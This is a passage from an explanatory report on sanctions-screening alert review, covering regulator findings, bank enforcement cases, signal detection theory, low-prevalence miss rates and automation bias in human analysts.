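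Firms must also report a freeze or rejection. American firms have had to use OFAC's electronic system for this since 8 August 2024, according to America's Credit Unions' *We have a hit on the OFAC List. Now what?*. The Wolfsberg Group expects reviewers to record the reasons for their decision on every alert, including those that lead to no action.

Level 2 can overrule level 1, and the compliance department can usually overrule both. Level 2 will correct the mistake if an analyst escalates a false alert, but if the analyst wrongly discounts a true one, the payment goes out and the alert may get no further review. Some firms therefore require a second person to approve each decision ("four-eye review"), while others check a sample afterwards.

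Analysts also need to know where to send a doubtful case. According to Mondaq's *New OFSI decision gives best guidance yet on sanctions due diligence*, Bank of Scotland had no clear procedure for escalating a possible sanctions match, which made its breach worse.

### Minutes of work and days of waiting

The bank in the earlier base-rate example had 2,019 alerts from a million customers. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 340 hours, or roughly nine weeks of one analyst's time. If 100 of them also need two hours each at level 2, that adds 200 hours, so 5% of the alerts take more than a third of the total time.

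Ten minutes per alert is an assumption, and published figures vary widely. At the two minutes that ACAMS Today reported for one American bank, the 2,019 alerts would take 67 hours. At IHS Markit's figure of an hour or more per ship, they would take over 2,000 hours, though IHS Markit sold data that shortens the work.

A bank that rescreened every customer daily would get the same alerts every day unless it suppressed those it had already cleared. Banks do this with "good guys" lists of known false matches. But a bank may then miss a true match if the sanctions list entry changes or a government lists someone new with a similar name.

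The best figures on how long firms take to resolve alerts come from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), around 44% of firms reported resolving name alerts within one working day on average, and 47% reported the same for payment alerts. Over a quarter took three to five days for name alerts, and around a fifth took that long for payment alerts. The FCA has no commercial interest in the results, but the firms were describing their own performance to a regulator that can fine them, and an average can hide a few very late cases.

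These figures include waiting time, while the ten minutes covers only the review. A payment alert that takes ten minutes to review and a day to resolve spends nearly all of that day waiting for an analyst or for another bank to reply. Faster reviewing shortens only the wait for an analyst.

### A vessel alert in three kinds of firm

A vessel alert can reach a charterer, a bank and an insurer at different points in the same voyage, and the timing largely determines what each can do about it.

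A charterer, which hires a ship to carry cargo, usually screens the ship before signing. If the ship has an unexplained AIS gap, the charterer can ask the owner for the ship's log, ownership papers, and documents showing where earlier cargoes came from. If the answers are poor, the charterer can hire another ship, but this is no longer realistic once the cargo is on board. If the alert arrives then, the ship may have to wait while the charterer investigates, and the charterer may owe the owner a daily charge for the delay (demurrage).

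Suppose a three-day wait costs £60,000 and a miss would cost £160,000, as in the earlier example. Under the cost rule for thresholds, holding the ship pays only if the chance of evasion is above 37.5%, whereas a £20 review before signing pays if the chance is above one in 8,000. These costs are invented, and a firm that fears a settlement in the hundreds of millions would hold the ship at much lower odds, but screening it before signing would still be far cheaper.

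A trade-finance bank often sees the alert later. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once it receives documents, such as a bill of lading, that meet agreed terms. A second bank may add its own promise, called a confirmation. The confirming bank may therefore not learn the ship's name until the documents arrive, when the goods are already at sea and all it can decide is whether to pay.

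The Singapore Judiciary's *Incorporating and interpreting sanctions clauses in confirmations for letters of credit* covers a dispute from 2019 between JPMorgan and Kuvera, a Singapore coal trader. Kuvera had advanced money for a cargo travelling on the *Omnia*, and JPMorgan had confirmed the letters of credit that were to repay it. When Kuvera presented its documents, JPMorgan's screening found the ship on an internal list. The bank had listed the *Omnia* because it suspected that the ship's ultimate owner was Syrian, but the ship was not on OFAC's list. JPMorgan refused to pay in December, and the letters of credit expired that month.

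JPMorgan's confirmations included a clause excusing it from paying if a vessel was on a US sanctions list or "otherwise" subject to US restrictions. Singapore's Court of Appeal accepted the clause but ruled in 2023 that the bank had not proved that it applied, so an alert that justified asking questions did not justify refusing to pay. The ship had been Syrian-owned under another name in 2015, but that did not show who owned it in 2019. The court also ruled that preferring a lawsuit to an OFAC penalty did not entitle the bank to withhold payment.

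An insurer may face the same problem when it writes the policy, while the policy is running, or when someone makes a claim. The FCA describes a claim submitted after a policy had ended. The insurer had obtained contractual assurances when it agreed the cover, but found inconsistencies that pointed to Russian oil products. It asked for more information and independently analysed the ship's movements. When neither step resolved its concerns, it escalated and reported the case. It had already carried the risk for the whole policy, so its inquiry could affect only the claim.

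Some firms write sanctions exclusion clauses into their contracts so that they can suspend a service while they investigate. This protects the firm, but the customer bears any losses from the delay. A shipowner whose cover is suspended may be unable to sail, and one with a pending claim may have to pay for repairs during the investigation.

### Alerts with no list entry to check

An alert about an AIS gap often gives the analyst no list entry to check, because it concerns the ship's conduct rather than its identity. The analyst has to look for evidence that the voyage was innocent, such as a radar image, a port record or the cargo's origin papers, and that evidence may not exist.

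An internal list is only a partial remedy. Its entries record a firm's own suspicions, so a perfect match shows only that the firm has suspected the ship before, not that the suspicion is correct. Outsiders also cannot check such lists in advance. Law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that JPMorgan's list, unlike OFAC's, was not public, so Kuvera could not have found the *Omnia* on it before advancing the money.

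The Wolfsberg Group, which includes JPMorgan, recommends that firms set minimum standards for adding names to internal lists, review the lists regularly to remove outdated information and, ideally, put a time limit on each entry. The case of the *Omnia* shows why these measures are needed, because the strongest evidence about its ownership was four years old.

Internal lists can still be useful. The FCA describes a retail bank whose new client was receiving money from companies linked to suspected Russian fuel. The payment messages contained no warning signs, but the bank's monitoring found that the client's declared business did not fit with counterparties in regional oil transport. After checking public sources, the bank stopped the payments and added the companies to its exclusion list. The FCA says the checks confirmed "potential exposure" to evasion, which is a good reason to stop and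 investigate but is not proof. An analyst who later gets an alert on one of those companies should be able to see that the bank listed it on suspicion.

### The FCA's 2026 review

The FCA's review, published on 28 May 2026, draws on assessments of more than 150 firms since February 2022. The FCA chose some of this work based on intelligence and firms' own breach reports, so the firms it assessed may have had more problems than average.

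Deficiencies in screening and alert management were the most common causes of suspected breaches reported to the FCA. The FCA also names weak due diligence and poor handling of frozen assets and licences, but gives no count for each cause. In 2025, firms took an average of 116 days to report a potential breach after identifying it, four days fewer than in 2024.

The review also tested firms' screening systems with sanctioned names. The FCA reports that 90% of the alerts raised identified the right party when the names matched exactly, and 75% did when the names had small changes such as a different spelling. The wording is unclear, but these figures seem likely to be shares of the names tested. If so, the systems missed one exact name in ten, a poor result for the easiest task in screening. Results improved during the programme.

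Some of the causes had little to do with fuzzy matching. Titles left in the name field lowered scores below the threshold. Some systems excluded one-word names by default, and some very long names exceeded a character limit and failed without raising an alert. One wholesale bank could detect a ship's name only if it had a prefix or followed a particular format. The bank processed payments in which the names of ships linked to a sanctioned person appeared in a simpler form.

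In several cases, firms had to ask their vendor why a name had not raised an alert. The FCA also found that lists supplied by vendors contained errors and omissions, and that some firms accepted a vendor's assurances without doing enough testing of their own. When one retail bank's external screening system went down, thousands of payments queued without being screened.

The usual problems in handling alerts were delay and poor checking. Some firms missed their own deadlines or had no effective quality control, and others could not tell the FCA how long their alerts took. At a wholesale bank, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped a mandatory escalation. They missed the link between a customer's salary payments and ships associated with sanctioned people, and the bank paid the salaries.

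Holding a payment does not restrict the rest of an account, and some firms left accounts open while they investigated a possible match. At those firms, a newly sanctioned customer whose alert takes five days to review has five days to move his money. The FCA includes transfers made shortly after a sanctions listing among the patterns in breach reports. At one retail bank, staff correctly marked a sanctioned customer's account but didn't know how to restrict it, so a debit card payment and an internal transfer still went through.

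The better firms set clear deadlines, recorded the reasons for each decision, and tested the quality of completed investigations. For trade sanctions, some combined vessel tracking with ownership research and document reviews, and used public data to check the claims in trade documents. The FCA counts this as stronger practice, but gives no figures on how many breaches these checks caught or how many lawful shipments they delayed.

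An analyst may work for years without finding a true match. In financial-crime returns for 2024–25, about 95% of the firms that screened automatically or repeatedly reported no true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% reported none among the payments they screened. Most of these firms probably had no sanctioned customers to find, but a firm with a broken screening system would have reported the same result.

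### Starling Bank

Starling, an app-based British bank, had such a system. The regulator, the FCA, fined it £28.96 million (*Final Notice*, 2024), partly for weak sanctions controls and partly for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

From July 2017 to January 2023, a wrong setting caused Starling to screen individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the sanctions list, those with UK citizenship or residency. Analysts could not have caught a match with any of the other 3,049, because the software never compared customers with them. At least one sanctioned person opened an account.

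In the seven months to 30 January 2023, the software raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers. This was an obvious warning sign, but Starling did not track the number of alerts, so nobody noticed until the compliance department reviewed the system. The FCA had written to Starling in March 2021 about its practice of screening only against people with UK links, nearly two years before the bank traced the problem to a setting.

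Starling then corrected the setting and rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks. It also reviewed nearly four million past payments, because it had been screening payments with a tool designed for customers. The table applies two assumed review times to the resulting alerts, because the FCA does not say how long Starling's staff spent on each alert.

| Starling's review | Alerts | Hours at two minutes each | Hours at ten minutes each |
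|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million customers | about 48,000 | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| 3,988,143 payments | 795,712 | 26,500 | 132,600 |

About 1.4% of customers set off an alert, seven times the rate in the earlier example, and there was one alert for every five payments. Reviewing the payment alerts alone, at ten minutes each, would take about 80 analysts a year. The payment review ran from May 2023 to September 2024 and found potential breaches, which Starling reported to the authorities.

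## How long runs of false alerts affect analysts' attention

Analysts who work for years without finding a true match learn that the next alert is almost certainly false. Psychologists have found that people who face similar odds, such as airport baggage screeners and radiologists, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, mostly because they demand more evidence before reporting one.

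### Skill and the cut-off

Signal detection theory distinguishes between how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart and how much evidence that person needs before saying "match". Suppose an analyst compares names, birth dates and addresses and judges how strong each match looks overall. On a numerical scale, these judgments average 0 for false alerts and 3 for true matches. Each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two overlap a little. The distance between the averages, here 3, is the analyst's *sensitivity*. The point on the scale at which the analyst escalates an alert instead of closing it is the *criterion*, or cut-off.

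With a cut-off of 1.5, halfway between the averages, the analyst wrongly closes about 7% of true matches and escalates about 7% of false alerts. If the cut-off moves to 2.5, misses rise to about 31% and false escalations fall to 0.6%. The analyst's skill is unchanged, because the two curves have not moved.

The table applies this to the earlier base-rate example, in which a bank had 19 true alerts and 2,000 false ones.

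| Cut-off | True matches missed (of 19) | False alerts escalated (of 2,000) | Decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 368 | 81.7% |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 134 | 93.3% |
| 2.5 | 5.9 | 12 | 99.1% |
| 3.05 | 9.9 | 2 | 99.4% |

The more matches the analyst misses, the better the accuracy figure looks. An analyst who closed all 2,019 alerts unread would also score 99.1%.

If *d* is the sensitivity, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is:

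*d* ÷ 2 + ln[(false alerts ÷ true alerts) × (cost of a false escalation ÷ cost of a miss)] ÷ *d*

For someone who counts every mistake equally, the best cut-off is 1.5 + ln(2,000 ÷ 19) ÷ 3, or about 3.05. This gives the fewest errors possible but misses half of the sanctioned customers. If a miss costs the bank £160,000, as before, and a needless two-hour investigation costs £240 (twelve times the £20 for a ten-minute check), the bank's best cut-off is about 0.9. An analyst who wants to be right as often as possible can therefore set the cut-off far too high for the bank.

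Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires telling true matches from false ones more accurately, and the obvious way to do that is to get better information, such as a date of birth that was missing.

### Experiments with rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, participants missed 7% of them. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were quicker to answer that nothing was there. In a second experiment, participants missed 11% of targets that appeared in 44% of pictures, 25% of those that appeared in 10%, and 52% of those that appeared in 1%. In the bank example, the share of true alerts is also about 1%.

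Wolfe's group later repeated the test with X-ray images of luggage. Participants missed 20% of the weapons when half the bags held one and 46% when 2% did.

Extremely rare targets may be even harder to find. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, which could explain some of the gap.

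Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that even security officers who had just been trained were worse at spotting banned objects when those objects were rare. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the officers checked five sets of bags, and banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers were better at spotting the objects in the fourth set, and some of that improvement lasted into the fifth.

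The study closest to real working conditions involved radiologists. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session. That session was also free of the usual interruptions, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

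*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence moved the cut-off strongly towards "absent", by 1.8 standard deviations (a unit based on how much participants differ, not points on the scale above). Sensitivity changed by 0.13, which was not reliably different from zero. The shift in cut-off did not differ reliably between professionals and novices. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that the average may be too high. Few of the experiments used a prevalence below 1%, where sanctions analysts often work.

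### The effect of feedback

The shift was much larger when participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this is because, when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct, so people learn to expect it. Without feedback, the shift sometimes disappears. When participants had to match unfamiliar faces, for example, it appeared only if they received feedback. In some tasks where people sort single items into categories, withholding feedback reversed the shift, and participants began to count weaker cases as members of the rare category.

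Alert review is more like face matching than like a search for hidden tools, because an analyst reviewing an alert also compares two records of identity. This is a serious reason to doubt that bank analysts would miss matches at the rates found in the laboratory.

However, analysts do get some feedback, mostly about one kind of error. A level 2 investigator may well send back a false alert that a level 1 analyst escalates, but usually nobody notices when the analyst wrongly closes a true one. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them more willing to report a target. Feedback that mentions only false escalations could plausibly make analysts less willing to escalate, although none of these experiments tested that in a bank.

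### Which remedies worked

Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task in 2007, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one change helped people find more of the rare targets. It added short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they were right. The bursts also increased false alarms, but for a bank with the costs above, the extra detections would be worth the extra false alarms.

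Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea on 102 students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback, either in a block halfway through or scattered among the others, and both arrangements improved detection in the ordinary trials. Students also took longer to answer "absent", about 3.0 seconds instead of 2.8. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so detection improved without the rise in false alarms that Wolfe's group had found.

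In a further experiment with two target letters, the added trials mainly improved detection of the letter that appeared more often in them. If the same holds for sanctions work, practice on respelled Russian names may do little to help an analyst detect front companies. "What a maritime signal should be allowed to decide" covers whether firms should plant test alerts among real ones.

Other remedies have a mixed record. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets faster and more accurately. Becker and colleagues report that studies have produced conflicting results on whether a second searcher helps. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

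In one attempted remedy, researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled the target. This eliminated the effect of rarity, but it also produced a selection on every trial, including those without a target. Researchers therefore added a second step, in which participants decided whether the selected item was the target, but Becker and colleagues note that the effect then returned. Sanctions screening has much the same two steps, in which the software picks out the closest list entry and the analyst decides whether it is the right one.

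### Tiredness, distrust and routine overrides

People often use "alert fatigue" to describe several effects with different causes. When true matches are rare, analysts can require stronger evidence before treating an alert as a match, even when they aren't tired. Three other effects could add to this one.

*Vigilance decline* is a fall in detection as people spend longer on a task. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps, once a second, and report the occasional double step. Each half hour of the two-hour watch had the same number of double steps. Participants missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and 26% in the second. The miss rate rose only slightly after that, reaching 28% in the last half hour.

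In the Mackworth clock test, the clock hand's double step lasts only a moment, so anyone whose attention lapses will miss it. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, contrasts such tasks with medical screening, where the image stays in view until the reader moves on. Sanctions alerts also stay on the screen, so a lapse of a few seconds should do no harm, although a tired analyst may read an alert less carefully late in the day.

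People also respond less to alarms they have learned to distrust. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave participants another task to do while alarms sounded, and made 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms true. About nine in ten participants matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when 25% were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms. People who respond at that rate and can't tell which alarms are true will miss about three quarters of the true ones.

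A bank analyst who behaved this way would investigate about 1% of alerts. Analysts cannot openly ignore the other 99%, because the firm expects a decision on each one. If they lose trust in the alerts, they are more likely to give them a cursory check.

In hospitals, software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors can override the warnings. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, examined 157,483 such alerts and found prescribers overrode 53% of them. They overrode about 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about patients' kidney function. When the researchers reviewed samples of these overrides, they judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A high override rate may therefore mean that the alerts are poor or that people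 are dismissing good ones, and a bank that closes 99% of its alerts cannot tell which from that rate alone.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary-care clinicians. The likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in a patient's visit, and it also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. But the study found no decline in responses to a newly introduced alert over time. The number of alerts and repeats at the time of a decision seems to have mattered more than long exposure to alerts. If this applies to banks, the "good guys" lists that suppress repeat alerts may also help analysts concentrate on the rest.

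### Evidence from sanctions and money-laundering analysts

There is very little direct evidence on how long runs of false alerts affect sanctions analysts' attention. No published experiment seems to have varied the share of true alerts and measured how many true matches analysts missed. Surveys and interviews with anti-money-laundering staff are mostly about how they judge risk, not whether their accuracy falls after hundreds of false alerts. *Dynamic Trust Modulation and Human Oversight in AI Driven AML Systems*, a literature review that covers decision fatigue, describes a critical gap in research on the human side of these systems.

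The lack of data is also a problem for people who model alert review. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments, including the queue of alerts awaiting an analyst. It assumes a median review time of six minutes because its developers had no public source for one. It also assumes that analysts would stop between 50% and 85% of fraudulent payments, depending on the type of fraud, and warns that every result about staffing depends on these assumptions.

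The effect of false alerts on attention is not much better documented in computer security, where analysts also deal with many of them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the loss of decision quality as the drop in an analyst's accuracy since the start of a shift. This would be useful to measure, but as evidence of such a drop the survey cites only analysts' own perceptions and practitioners' reports.

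Researchers could use banks' alert logs to check whether analysts spend less time on each alert late in the day, or escalate fewer after a long run of false ones. The logs alone would not reveal whether analysts missed more true matches, because a wrongly closed alert looks the same as a correctly closed one. Wolfe describes the same problem in radiology, where a patient with a missed cancer may leave the clinic and the researcher never learns of the error. The known cases are also inconclusive, because either could have happened without a long run of false alerts. The Bank of Scotland employee misread a customer's sanctions status, and the analysts whom the FCA found skipping a mandatory escalation were under pressure to meet targets.

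For now, the laboratory results have to serve as a guide, but some features of alert review limit how far they apply. Participants in most of these experiments search a crowded picture. Caruso and colleagues describe a model in which the rarity of targets affects both how much evidence a person needs to call something a target and how long the person searches before giving up. An analyst comparing two birth dates has hardly anything to search for, so only the first effect matters much. An analyst tracing a ship's owners through company registers also has to decide when to stop looking, and may stop early if they expect to find nothing.

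Analysts also have minutes or hours to make a decision, while laboratory participants have seconds. The extra time lets analysts fetch missing information, but it may not be enough to lower their cut-off. In the meta-analysis, time limits made no reliable difference to the shift, and forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that part of the laboratory effect may also come from the habit of pressing the same "absent" button hundreds of times. Analysts who must write down a reason for each decision are less likely to respond out of habit, unless they can choose a stock phrase from a menu.

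Four-eyes review could help more, because the second person also checks the alerts that the first one closes. If two analysts each miss 31% of true matches independently, both will miss only about 10% of them. But their errors may not be independent, because the same missing birth date may mislead them both, and the second reviewer also expects nearly every alert to be false.

Checking a sample of closed alerts is cheaper but unlikely to uncover the problem. With a cut-off of 2.5, the analyst in the example closes about 1,994 alerts, including six true matches. A random check of 5% of those closures would miss all six about three times in four, and the analyst's work would then appear faultless.

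## When analysts rely too much on the score

An analyst who expects most alerts to be false may still defer to the score attached to them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of checking the evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on a wrong suggestion, as when an analyst turns away a lawful tanker because the software graded it "high". In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem that the software did not flag, as when an analyst skips the ownership check on a ship graded "low". Something similar happened at Starling, where nobody checked when the software raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months.

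### Distrust of alerts and deference to grades

Analysts can distrust a noisy system and still show automation bias. Suppose the software in the base-rate example also grades its 2,019 alerts, marking 1,919 "low", including five true matches, and 100 "high", including 14 true matches. After hundreds of false alerts, the analyst closes the low ones at a glance. The analyst escalates all the high ones because they are few and a manager may ask about them later.

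This analyst misses five sanctioned customers and escalates 86 innocent ones. About 95.5% of the decisions are right, but a rule that closed every low alert and escalated every high one would have produced the same result. The bank pays for the review so that someone will find the five true matches graded "low", but the analyst never looked for them.

### A flight simulator with a fallible aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic experiment, and Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

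The aid was right on 88 of 100 events. It failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers warned the students that the aid could fail and told them the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of them. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

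The aid still helped overall, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to about 84. The extra errors made by students with the aid came where it failed. Such errors matter more in sanctions screening than in this simulator, because an evader deliberately tries to create cases where the software fails.

The students followed the aid even though they didn't think it was perfect. They guessed that it gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

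### Doctors given wrong suggestions

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

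These figures overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice. If a radiologist working alone would have got 60% right, for example, good suggestions would account for 20 points of the 60-point gap and bad ones for the other 40.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans both with and without AI. It also comes closer to alert review, since some of the AI's findings were false alerts. On the scans where the AI raised false alerts, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. With 30 readings per group, the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain,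 but the most experienced readers seem to have resisted the false alerts much better.

Other research also suggests that expertise on the task matters. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. The four that did not report it all tested experts on work like their own, and the few studies of such experts that did report it found much weaker evidence. A bank's level 2 investigators may therefore be less prone to automation bias than students in a simulator, but a new level 1 analyst with a daily target has more in common with the online workers.

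### How a score sways judgement

People could follow a wrong instruction because they never look at the contrary evidence, or because they look and discount it. To distinguish between these explanations, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine that they were pilots with one failing engine. The computer indicated one engine and the gauges indicated the other. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the two sources were. On average, they showed no preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges, rather than checked and disbelieved them.

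Several common features of the screen can give an analyst less reason to look closely at an alert. Many systems sort the queue by score, so analysts review the lowest-scored alerts in whatever time is left. The order also shows which alerts the software rated riskier, even if the score is hidden. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) used a similar setup in a ship-monitoring task, where an imperfect algorithm highlighted whichever of six ships it rated most likely to be hostile. Someone who watched only the highlighted ship would miss the hostile one whenever the algorithm was wrong.

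Colour bands exaggerate small differences. On Kpler's scale, a ship with 59 points is "emerging" and one with 60 is "elevated". If the first is shown in yellow and the second in orange, an analyst may treat them as different kinds of ship.

A score can also change how analysts interpret the evidence they do check. *Anchoring* is the tendency to keep a judgement close to a number seen beforehand. An analyst who has just seen a match score of 97 may dismiss a different birth year as a typing error, but after a score of 81 may treat the same difference as proof that the records describe two people.

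Software can now add a written reason to a score. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an AI agent that could depart from a fraud classifier's result and explain why. Its explanations were coherent, but they inspired misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. It is less clear whether fluent text sways people more than a score alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible in medicine, but found no study that tested it directly.

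People are also less likely to correct software when doing so takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggested labels that they were told came from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when each correction required more effort. In many screening systems, an analyst can accept a grade with one click but has to write a paragraph to overrule it. A tight deadline leaves less time to write that paragraph.

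Analysts also face more personal risk if they overrule a "high" grade than if they accept it. If they close the alert and the customer turns out to be sanctioned, the file will show that they ignored a warning. If they escalate a false alert, they have only wasted a colleague's time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Leaving a grade alone may therefore feel safer than changing it, whether the grade is high or low.

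### Fraud analysts given scores and explanations

The experiments closest to sanctions screening involve three professional fraud analysts who review card payments to a large online retailer. A model scores every payment, and the analysts mostly see those with mid-range scores, where its prediction is uncertain.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had these analysts accept or decline 1,300 past payments, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, then the data with the model's score, and finally the data and score with an explanation. The explanation listed the six details that had most affected the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

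*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more realistic. Only about 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real queue, and analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague. Some explanations listed details chosen at random.

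| What analysts saw | 2021: correct decisions | 2022: correct decisions | 2022: fraud caught | 2022: payments escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62% | 77% | 49% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 49% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and real explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 38–41% | 2.6–3.2% |
| Data, score and random explanation | not tested | 83% | 39% | 1.2% |

In 2021, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to little better than random guessing. Automation bias doesn't seem to explain the loss of accuracy. Analysts who all deferred to the same score should have agreed with each other more, but on payments that all three reviewed, average agreement fell from 77% to 63%. That comparison rests on only about 25 payments at each stage, so the fall in agreement may be due to chance.

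In 2022, analysts were more accurate with the score because they declined fewer honest customers. The share of fraud they caught stayed the same. Since 15% of payments were fraudulent, an analyst who approved every payment would have been right 85% of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. When each error was weighted by its cost to the retailer, the score made no significant difference.

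The fall in escalations would concern a bank more. The score cut the average time per payment from 79 seconds to 51. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted ten minutes of extra work for each escalation, so by their figures, fewer escalations account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. This would look like a success in an efficiency report, even though senior staff looked at fewer than half as many doubtful payments and the analysts had not become any better at finding fraud.

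Real explanations made the analysts more confident without improving their decisions. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, and of 27–36% with a real explanation added. They rated the random explanations as poor, yet performed about as well with them as with the real ones. They caught less fraud with either kind of explanation than with the score alone, though the difference was not statistically significant for any of the real explanations.

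Neither experiment measured automation bias directly, because the analysts did not record a judgement before seeing the score. The stages also ran in a fixed order, so practice may explain some of the differences. There were three analysts, all from one retailer, so the firmest conclusion is that a bank should test a new score on its own staff, at a realistic rate of true alerts, before assuming that it helps.

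### When people ignore good advice

*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting automated advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative. The doctors described earlier made a similar mistake. They overrode most kidney warnings and were usually wrong to do so.

Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias (switching to wrong AI advice) and algorithm aversion (rejecting correct AI advice) in the same people. They compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

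In the easier rounds, members of the public switched to wrong AI advice in 9% of trials. Cadets changed their answers less often overall, which Kahn and colleagues tentatively attribute to their training. But the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77% of practice aircraft right, while the public got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The public therefore had more reason to take advice than the cadets did.

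The system's track record partly determines which error is more likely. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using a system. But a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If 99% of a name-matching system's alerts are false, the main result should therefore be that staff distrust them. If the same system rarely seems to miss anyone, staff may also rely too much on the absence of an alert.

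If better software produced fewer false alerts, analysts would have more reason to take each one seriously, but also more reason to trust the software when it was wrong.

Analysts who use vessel risk scores seldom learn whether a flagged ship was evading sanctions. Without that feedback, they can't tell whether the scores were right, so their trust may depend more on the vendor's reputation than on the software's record.

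### Which remedies reduce wrong agreement

Making people agree with the software less often helps only if they still accept its advice when it is right. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who monitor drones for cyberattacks, therefore measures how often operators rightly switch to the AI's answer and how often they rightly keep their own.

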